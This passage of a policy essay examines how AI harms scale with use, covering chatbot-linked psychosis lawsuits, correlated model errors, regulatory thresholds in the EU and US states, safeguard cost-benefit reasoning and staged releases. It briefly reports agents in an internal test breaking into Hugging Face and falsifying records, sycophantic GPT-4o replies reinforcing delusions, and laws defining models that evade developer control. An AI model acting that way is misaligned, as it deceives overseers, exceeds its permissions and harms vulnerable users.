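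*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes in detail the case of a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Shah and Morrin considered the chatbot one of several factors but not the main cause, which their title indicates was a drug. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the evidence so far can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Loneliness may be both a cause and an effect of chatbot use. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a 12-month study in which lonely people turned to chatbots for company and may have become lonelier as a result.

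Courts are considering the question through lawsuits about individual users. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a growing number of lawsuits in 2026. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) covers a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

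These complaints give one side's account. A trial can reveal evidence that researchers never see, such as the full conversations and a company's internal warnings. But a court decides whether a product contributed to one person's injury, so even if many plaintiffs won, the verdicts wouldn't show how often such injuries occur among hundreds of millions of users.

### When organisations fail together

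The formula for expected harm works for separate incidents like these, but it leaves out cases where a system that many organisations depend on fails for all of them at once.

If 1,000 organisations each have a 1% chance that their software fails in a given year, the expected number of failures is ten, whether they all use different software or all share one system. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which each organisation has its own product but all the products run on one model. In that case, each product has a 0.5% chance of failing, and so does the model.

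| Arrangement | Expected failures | Chance that nobody fails | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate software | 10 | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| Separate products, one model | 10 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| One shared system | 10 | 99% | 1% |

The shared system will look the safest for a long time, because nothing goes wrong in 99 years out of 100. In the remaining year, all 1,000 organisations fail at once. Each failure does more harm when it coincides with many others. If the organisations are hospitals, for example, neighbouring hospitals can take the patients of the ten that fail in a typical year with separate software, but there is nowhere to send the patients of all 1,000. If total harm grew with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, expected harm would be about 110 with separate software and 10,000 with the shared system.

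Organisations often share the same system because few have the resources to build their own, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) observes. Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*, after fields planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that it can do harm even when the algorithm doesn't malfunction. When every employer ranks applicants with the same algorithm, their decisions taken together can be worse than if each had used a less accurate method of its own. If one employer overlooks a good applicant, a rival with a different method may still find them, but a rival with the same algorithm will overlook them too.

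Buying models from different suppliers only partly protects against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they were from different companies. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Shared errors also make it riskier to have one model check another's work, because the checker may well make the same mistake.

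Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got no interviews.

Some of that gap is justified, since any sensible employer would reject an applicant with the wrong qualifications. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that the amount of monoculture researchers find depends on what they count as independence. Difficulty alone will tend to make models fail on the same questions, but it doesn't easily explain why they choose the same wrong answer. A tempting wrong option could explain that.

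Raghavan helped raise the alarm about many firms using the same algorithm, but in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics have exaggerated part of the problem. They point out that if 90 firms each hire a different person from 100 applicants, ten people will be without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A single algorithm may also be easier to check for discrimination and to correct. They concede that several algorithms bring in more information, although one system could combine them all. Their argument is convincing for jobs, where the number of places is fixed. It doesn't apply to medical diagnosis, where a second opinion from the same system can repeat a mistake that another system would have caught, or to a fault that stops the software in 1,000 hospitals at once.

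### Complex and tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow asked in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why some technologies keep having serious accidents even though their operators are careful. He began with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water the reactor needed.

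Perrow judged systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a *complex* system, small faults can combine in ways nobody planned for and operators can't easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one step follows another so quickly that there is no time to think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so someone can usually sort out a problem in one department before it spreads. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that such systems will sooner or later have accidents that no operator could have prevented. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. He added that extra safety devices can make matters worse, because they give the system more parts that can interact.

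The GPT-4o update had both features to some degree. Several changes that looked harmless on their own combined to produce the flattery, and OpenAI finished releasing the update to all users two days before it understood the problem. Still, most people who use a chatbot are loosely coupled to it, since they can read a reply, doubt it and ask someone else. Coupling gets tighter when agents at many companies run on the same model and act on each other's output without waiting for a person.

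Other researchers replied to Perrow that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled yet have very few serious accidents, because their staff train constantly and are free to stop the work. His theory is therefore more useful for finding where accidents will be hard to prevent than for proving that they must happen. It also suggests a simple precaution, loosening the coupling. If a supplier sends an update to ten of its 1,000 customers and waits a week before updating the rest, a fault that appears within days will hit ten organisations instead of 1,000.

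### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Undoing the flattering update was easy because OpenAI only had to restore the version from the week before. Removing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it took GPT-4o away from most users. Thousands protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back within days.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 of the protest posts. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks. One person who had used it as a partner in a creative business called losing it without notice a "huge blow". About 27% expressed emotional attachment. Lai also found many complaints that OpenAI had taken away people's choice. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), found thousands of posts about users' rights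 and how companies should govern AI. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, all belonging to people who cared enough to use the hashtag, so the percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general.

OpenAI (2026) retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, six months after the first attempt. By then only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its 800 million weekly users, the number would be 800,000. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and that OpenAI faced several wrongful-death suits that named the model.

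The users who depended most on GPT-4o were defending a model that other people blamed for deaths, and may have been defending the quality that made it risky. OpenAI had learned that they liked its warmth, and Fortune reports that they disliked a newer model partly because its guardrails discouraged the close relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. A company can't assume users will welcome the withdrawal of a harmful product, because the harm may be hard to tell apart from what they value.

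OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT was a mild test of dependence, because OpenAI had a replacement ready, outside developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products, and only a small share of users objected. A hospital that had built its appointments and records around one model would have far more to lose if that model were removed.

### Benefits and early warnings also grow with scale

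If a chatbot does each user more good than harm on average, giving it to ten times as many similar people does ten times as much net good. Expected benefit grows with the number of users just as expected harm does, so a large number of users can't by itself make a product bad. Some benefits are well documented. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) cites meta-analyses in which chatbots built on established therapies moderately reduced depression and anxiety. But those chatbots were structured programmes, and most people in distress who turn to a chatbot are probably using a general-purpose assistant.

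Even if the benefits outweigh the harms overall, more precautions become worthwhile as a product gains users. Suppose a £1 million safety improvement prevents one serious injury a year for every 10 million users. For a product with a million users, it prevents one injury every ten years, and the company might reasonably spend the money on something else. For a product with 800 million users, it prevents 80 injuries a year at the same cost. This is a good reason for laws to place extra duties on the largest services. The people who benefit are also often not the people who get hurt, so saving an office worker an hour does not help a patient whose delusions got worse.

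Wide use also reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI argues this in its account of the GPT-4o update, and the case supports it. Within two days of the full release, the company saw a problem that its tests had not shown. But a company can find a fault without exposing everyone to it. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 conversations, about 300,000 conversations give a 95% chance of at least one case. ChatGPT's users could have had that many conversations in minutes, and a trial with a small fraction of them would have reached the same number within days.

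Someone also has to recognise the case as harm. Flattery was easy to notice because people could post the absurd replies. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users drifting into delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, often with no single moment when the conversation becomes dangerous. In such cases, no single reply would look alarming in a screenshot, and the user may be the last to notice a problem. After the update, OpenAI promised to let volunteers try some new versions early. That should catch more faults like the flattery, but it will reveal a harm that takes a year to develop only if someone follows the volunteers for that long.

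## How laws turn the criteria into a line

A company needs to know whether it will have extra duties before it trains or sells a model, so lawmakers prefer numerical thresholds. They treat the computation used in training as a sign of capability, and count users to measure deployment scale. None of the main laws in Europe or the United States sets a numerical threshold for autonomy, though several mention it in their definitions.

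### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the risk of serious harm across the whole Union. They have to test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, a model gets this label if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

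The Act presumes high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. One such operation is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the line. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at a realistic 40% of their top speed, would finish in about a month.

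A developer can contest the label. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. In the same notification, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), that argument must be based on the model's capabilities, so a company whose expensive training run produced a mediocre model could submit the poor test results. The developer has the burden of proof, and the label stays if the Commission finds the argument too weak.

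The Commission can also label a model that is below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the reason, which is that such models may still pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or the software around them. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven things for the Commission to consider:

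- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users.

Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This threshold has much less force than 10²⁵, because the Commission still has to decide whether to apply the label. If it does, the developer must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons.

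A threshold of ten thousand registered business users is a crude measure of dependence. A firm that uses a model to polish emails counts the same as a hospital that uses one to run its appointments. The count can also miss people who use models with freely downloadable weights, because they don't have to register. The Commission's research service has looked for a better measure and published a study by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*.

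### Classing a system by its use

The AI Act also classifies systems by what they are used for, regardless of how the model was trained. A system is "high-risk" if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or is used in one of eight areas, which include hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. A small model that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, even though a much larger chatbot helping someone write a poem is not. Systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting incoming documents by type, are exempt unless they profile people.

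One product can fall under both routes. If recruitment software runs on a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the developer has duties for the model and the supplier has duties for the software.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. In 2026 the European Commission was also still consulting on how to decide which systems count as high-risk, through its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

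Classifying systems by use works well where people already know what can go wrong, as in hiring. It works less well for a general-purpose agent because nobody can list all its uses in advance, which is the reason Bucci gave against the calculator comparison.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's number (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). That total includes later fine-tuning and reward training. Any company that trains such a model has to publish a short report when it releases one. Most of the law's duties apply only to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

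These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
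- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that people can already get from a source "other than a foundation model". This is marginal risk with a sensible baseline, because a company can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's gives the same help.

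The definition takes autonomy into account but sets no numerical threshold for it. A cyberattack counts under the second item only if no person meaningfully oversaw it, so an attack in which a criminal directs a model step by step may not count. Deployment scale hardly matters, since the harm has to come from a single incident. A flattering chatbot that led a thousand people to stop taking medicine they needed would have caused a thousand separate incidents.

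California's law sets no capability level of its own, so its effect depends heavily on what each company writes in its framework. A large developer has to follow the levels it has published, but it can change them as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York and Illinois have copied most of this, including 10²⁶, the revenue test and the definition of catastrophic risk.

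| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's RAISE Act was much stronger in its first version. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes that version, which barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces that ban with duties to publish and report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the maximum fines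 fell to a tenth of what they were. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Illinois' SB 315 became law on 6 July. It was the first of the three laws to require an independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether a company is following its own framework and cannot have a financial interest in the company.

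California's law also defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from the Hugging Face break-in. Without deaths or injuries, OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get round its controls, had done so outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and had done so in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents did falsify records, but lawyers could dispute whether the incident met the other conditions.

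The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, also uses 10²⁶. The bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, but on 19 November one of its sponsors published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

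### Forty-five million users

The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, applies its strictest duties to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT was now a "very large online search engine". Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that it was the first AI chatbot with this status, and that OpenAI had counted about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function.

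OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the DSA, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. It will have to assess and reduce risks to minors, elections, public security and users' mental and physical wellbeing, and pay for a yearly outside audit. It will also have to give approved researchers access to data, which could help them find out whether chatbots harm users in distress. Fines can reach 6% of global revenue, or $600 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

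The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that only a fraction of ChatGPT's users use the search function. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* concludes that a service's functions matter more than its label. A chatbot with 200 million European users and no web search might therefore escape designation, even though flattery can harm users whether or not the chatbot searches the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission's supervision over the coming months to settle many of the open questions.

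Reddit, a discussion site, and Roblox, a games platform, crossed the Digital Services Act's line for very popular services on the same day. The Act also treats ChatGPT as a very popular service, and ChatGPT would have the same duties even if its model were quite weak.

### Training compute as a proxy

The 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds both use training compute as a *proxy*, an easily measured quantity that stands in for danger. Lawmakers had good reasons to choose it. Developers plan and pay for a training run long in advance, so, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, they should know before the run ends that it will cross the threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to prefer ones that are simple, that companies can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute is simple and can be estimated before training. It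 is also fairly easy to verify, because large runs need a lot of chips and electricity. Capability tests do worse on all three criteria, and developers can't run them until the model exists.

The AI Act's thresholds are also meant to be "strong predictors" of capability and risk, according to a passage of the Act quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models, but the size of a run is becoming a less reliable predictor of capability.

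One cause is that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A year after a model is trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a company can match it with about 7 × 10²⁵, which is below the American line. After another two years, the same ability takes about 7 × 10²⁴, which is below the European line too.

Computation at the time of use also weakens the link between training compute and capability. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens before answering, instead of 1,000, it does a hundred times as much computation and will often solve harder problems, even though its training compute is the same.

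Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model from about six months earlier. If so, a law that set its compute line between the two amounts would have covered the weaker model but not the stronger one. Epoch thought OpenAI had put more effort into reward training on a smaller model, and expected later models to use more compute again. OpenAI hadn't published either figure, so outsiders had to estimate them. The same lack of data makes it hard to verify that a company is below a line.

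A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called *distillation*. The first version of the RAISE Act defined it, but the final definition of a frontier model doesn't mention it. A distilled model could therefore have much of the larger model's ability while staying well under 10²⁶ training operations.

The obvious remedy is to update the threshold, but it isn't clear whether to raise or lower it. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, and the compute threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold should go up as companies train larger ones, though the models this drops could still be dangerous. If the aim is to cover every model that could help someone build a weapon, it should go down as such models take less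 compute to train.

Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, but it is a poor measure of danger. The EU mostly uses it to choose which models to examine, since a model's capabilities can override the presumption in either direction. The American state laws have no such override. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 itself that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

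### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate the company, for example once its yearly spending on AI research and development passes a certain amount. Governments already regulate banks this way, supervising how a bank manages its overall risks instead of approving each loan.

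Rules for the whole company fit some of the dangers better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so rules that apply only once a company releases a product would have come too late. Company-wide rules can cover security, internal use of AI and staff's freedom to report problems, whichever model is involved. A company also can't escape them by training a more efficient model.

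The three state laws already do some of this through their revenue test, and they require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. But revenue is a weak sign of what a company can build. A start-up with billions from investors but no revenue would have only the lighter duties, however capable its model was. Spending would be a better test in that case.

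Company-based rules fail when a dangerous ability becomes cheap to produce. A university group that fine-tunes a downloaded model may have too little revenue and spending to be covered. These rules work best while only a few rich companies can build the most dangerous models, which is also when a compute line works best.

### Liability for defective products

Toasters and toys need no such threshold. Companies can usually sell them without a special licence, but are liable if a defect hurts someone. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly extends this liability to software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules.

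A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose a chatbot praises a man for stopping his medicine and he ends up in hospital. He has to show that the product was defective, that he suffered an injury, and that the defect caused the injury. He doesn't have to show that the company was careless. A psychological injury counts if doctors recognise it.

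One patient would normally have no hope of proving a defect inside a neural network, so the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows it is likely. The company also remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce, which matters because the product can change over a weekend, as GPT-4o did.

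The directive has no minimum for compute, users or revenue, so it covers small developers that the other laws don't. But it excludes purely financial loss, so a customer who loses £5 because a chatbot misread a bank's terms has no claim under it. It also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a product can be liable for it.

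American law is less settled, because each state has its own rules and courts have often doubted that software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a 14-year-old. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claim was about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

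Liability gives a company a reason to prevent injuries that victims can trace to it and that it can afford to pay for. This incentive is much weaker for the largest harms. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most 1% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company far too little reason to be careful.

### A request without a threshold

None of these rules governed the most prominent decision of 2026 about who could use a model. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, as Transformer reported in *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal. Officials seemed worried that the wrong people would use the model for computer attacks, and they seemed to doubt that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government.

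Transformer argued that the White House had no specific authority to block a release and no concrete threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that might have worsened its already poor relationship with the government. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

The request has some merit. Mythos Preview had just completed a simulated attack on a company network that no earlier model had finished, and a line based on training compute doesn't take such results into account. SB 53 was already in force, but it requires companies to publish and report, and gives California no power to block a model's release. The EU has gone further, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and to fine a developer that refuses.

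But the request combined concern about danger with concern about who should get scarce computing power, and only the danger would justify treating the model as a risky technology. By June Anthropic was widening access again and had released a similar model to the public with safeguards. Because the White House had never named a threshold, outsiders couldn't tell whether the danger had fallen, the safeguards had become good enough, or Anthropic had found more chips. A written rule could have specified which test result justified the limit and what evidence would be enough to lift it.

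## Deciding when the evidence is incomplete

Officials and developers usually have to decide about a model before they have all the evidence they want. Putting off the decision is also a choice, because in the meantime people either use the model or go without it.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

A safeguard is worth its cost when the expected harm it prevents is larger:

p × r × H > C

A safeguard is worth its cost if p × r × H is greater than C, where p is the chance of the harm without the safeguard, r is the share of that chance the safeguard removes, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and removes nine-tenths of the chance of a $10 billion harm. It prevents p × $9 billion of expected harm, so it is worth buying if p is above about 0.22%, or 1 in 450. A safeguard can therefore be worth buying even if the harm will almost certainly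 never happen.

The rule doesn't justify every precaution. A second safeguard that cost the same and removed nine-tenths of the remaining chance would prevent only a tenth as much harm as the first, so it would be worth buying only if the original chance was above 2.2%.

People often disagree about p. If two groups put the chance of this $10 billion harm at 0.12% and 20%, as far apart as the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, the safeguard would prevent $10.8 million of expected harm on the lower estimate and $1.8 billion on the higher. The rule can't determine which estimate is right, but it narrows the argument to whether p is high enough to justify the safeguard. Two people who put the chance at 1% and 20% can agree to buy it without resolving their other disagreements.

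The calculation also leaves out who pays and who gets hurt. If lawsuits and lost customers could cost the developer at most $1 billion, the safeguard saves the developer money only when the chance of harm is above 2.2%. Between 0.22% and 2.2%, the company would save money by leaving the safeguard out, but other people would lose more than the company saved.

Money doesn't measure every loss, either. Governments put a price on deaths when they decide where to build crash barriers, but that price isn't enough to decide whether a company may expose people to a danger they never agreed to. Any price on a loss that nobody could recover from is close to arbitrary. The simple rule also leaves out the value of waiting to learn more before taking an irreversible step.

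### Who has to prove what

A government can allow a product to be sold until someone shows that it is dangerous, as most do with furniture, or keep it off the market until the maker has ruled out serious danger, as most do with new medicines. When there is little evidence, these two burdens of proof lead to opposite decisions about the same product.

The cost rule helps to choose between them. In the example, someone who insisted on proof that the harm was more likely than not would refuse the safeguard if the chance of harm were 40%, even though it would cost $20 million and prevent $3.6 billion of expected harm. But if the safeguard cost $4.5 billion, perhaps because it meant withdrawing a useful product, it would be worth the money only if the chance of harm were above 50%, and it would be reasonable to ask for strong evidence first. So it makes sense to require cheap, reversible safeguards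 until a developer has ruled out the danger, and to require evidence of danger before imposing very expensive ones.

"Ruled out" can't mean that the chance is zero, because no test could ever show that.

### What a clean test result leaves open

Suppose a developer runs a model 300 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is about 5% at a failure rate of 1% and lower at any higher rate, so statisticians give about 1% as the upper limit at 95% confidence. For n runs without a failure, this limit is about 3/n.

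If customers then run the model 10,000 times a day, a rate of 1% means 100 failures daily. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 runs can't show that. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 2,995 trials without a failure. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million.

Medical researchers have faced this problem too. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 article that urged doctors to report an upper limit on the risk of complications they had not yet seen, rather than treat them as impossible.

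Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses also has limits. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures in deployment this way, but cautions that the method assumes independent runs under fixed conditions. That assumption fails when an attacker rewords a request until it works, or when a single fault affects every customer at once.

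A developer can often fix a failure it has seen, or at least plan for it, so the failures nobody has seen yet are a bigger worry. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for deciding when to stop looking for them. After every test session, the developer records whether the system failed in a way that no earlier session had shown, then updates an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal another new kind of failure. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. With an ordinary 95% limit, a developer who checks after every session and stops as soon as the limit is low enough will stop too early more than 5% of the time.

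In a test on records of people using coding agents on public software projects, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to get the chance of a new kind of failure below 10%, which is a lenient target. It needed so many because the failures were so varied. At most 1,033 of about 5,000 sessions had failed, but a language model sorted the failures into 538 kinds. Using a cheap automated checker for most sessions cut the number that needed a reliable label to 896, but raised the total to 8,943.

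All these calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use. If they don't, more runs make the limit more precise only for the test conditions.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, but published only the smallest of its four versions. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI feared people would use the full model "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI knew how well the model wrote but didn't know whether anyone would misuse it.

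OpenAI then published larger versions in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, describes this *staged release* as a way to allow time to analyse risks and benefits. The smaller versions also served as a trial for the larger ones. In August, OpenAI wrote that it might change its plan to release the last version in response to misuse of the one it had just published or a finding by one of its research partners.

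Delaying the full release of GPT-2 made it hard for other researchers to check or build on the work for up to nine months, but nobody could have undone publishing everything at once if the model had proved dangerous. A delay was therefore defensible even if the danger was unlikely, though CSET, which welcomed the debate about publication, thought this particular model "not especially risky".

By November OpenAI had results from a Cornell University survey on how credible people found GPT-2's text. The average score rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the second-smallest version to 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest, so publishing the largest would add little to what people could already download. A partner at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it couldn't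 know of every threat. The lack of evidence was reassuring but not conclusive, because the closest substitute for the full model had been public only since August.

Several outsiders had meanwhile reproduced GPT-2, wholly or in part. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. If he had published it, the delay would have achieved much less. When a developer holds back a model that others can build, r in the cost rule shrinks as the others catch up.

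### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, but said it had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required these safeguards for a model that had reached a certain level of ability with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required them if Anthropic hadn't yet shown that the model was far enough below that level, which put the burden of proof on Anthropic.

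Anthropic had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need the extra protection. Opus 4 was better than Sonnet 3.7 at guiding people with no background in weapons. Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as telling Time that the company wasn't claiming to know the model was risky, but that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

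Anthropic's safeguards against misuse included separate programs that monitored what went into and came out of the model and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related information. They weren't meant to catch single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. To stop theft of the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are so large, this limit gives the company time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy a one-terabyte model.

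If Opus 4 didn't need the safeguards, Anthropic wasted some money and computing power and blocked some users' legitimate questions, but it could remove or adjust the safeguards later. If the model did need them and Anthropic had left them out, someone might have got real help with a weapon, or stolen the model's weights, which nobody could have taken back. Because the second mistake would have been so much worse, a fairly small chance that the model needed the safeguards was enough to justify using them.

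Anthropic learned mostly practical lessons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing the safeguards because it expected later models to need them, and using them early let it find problems sooner. The original question stayed open for a long time. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models was inconclusive, and nearly a year after Opus 4, Anthropic was still unsure whether even Mythos Preview had reached its threshold for known weapons. A policy of acting until someone rules out the danger may therefore last a long time, which is another reason to choose safeguards that people can tolerate.

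*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticises a different part of the decision. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define the next, stricter level of safeguards before releasing a model that needed this level, but by May 2025 it had not publicly done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. That may be accurate, but a burden of proof is less useful to the public if the company that has to meet it can also change it.

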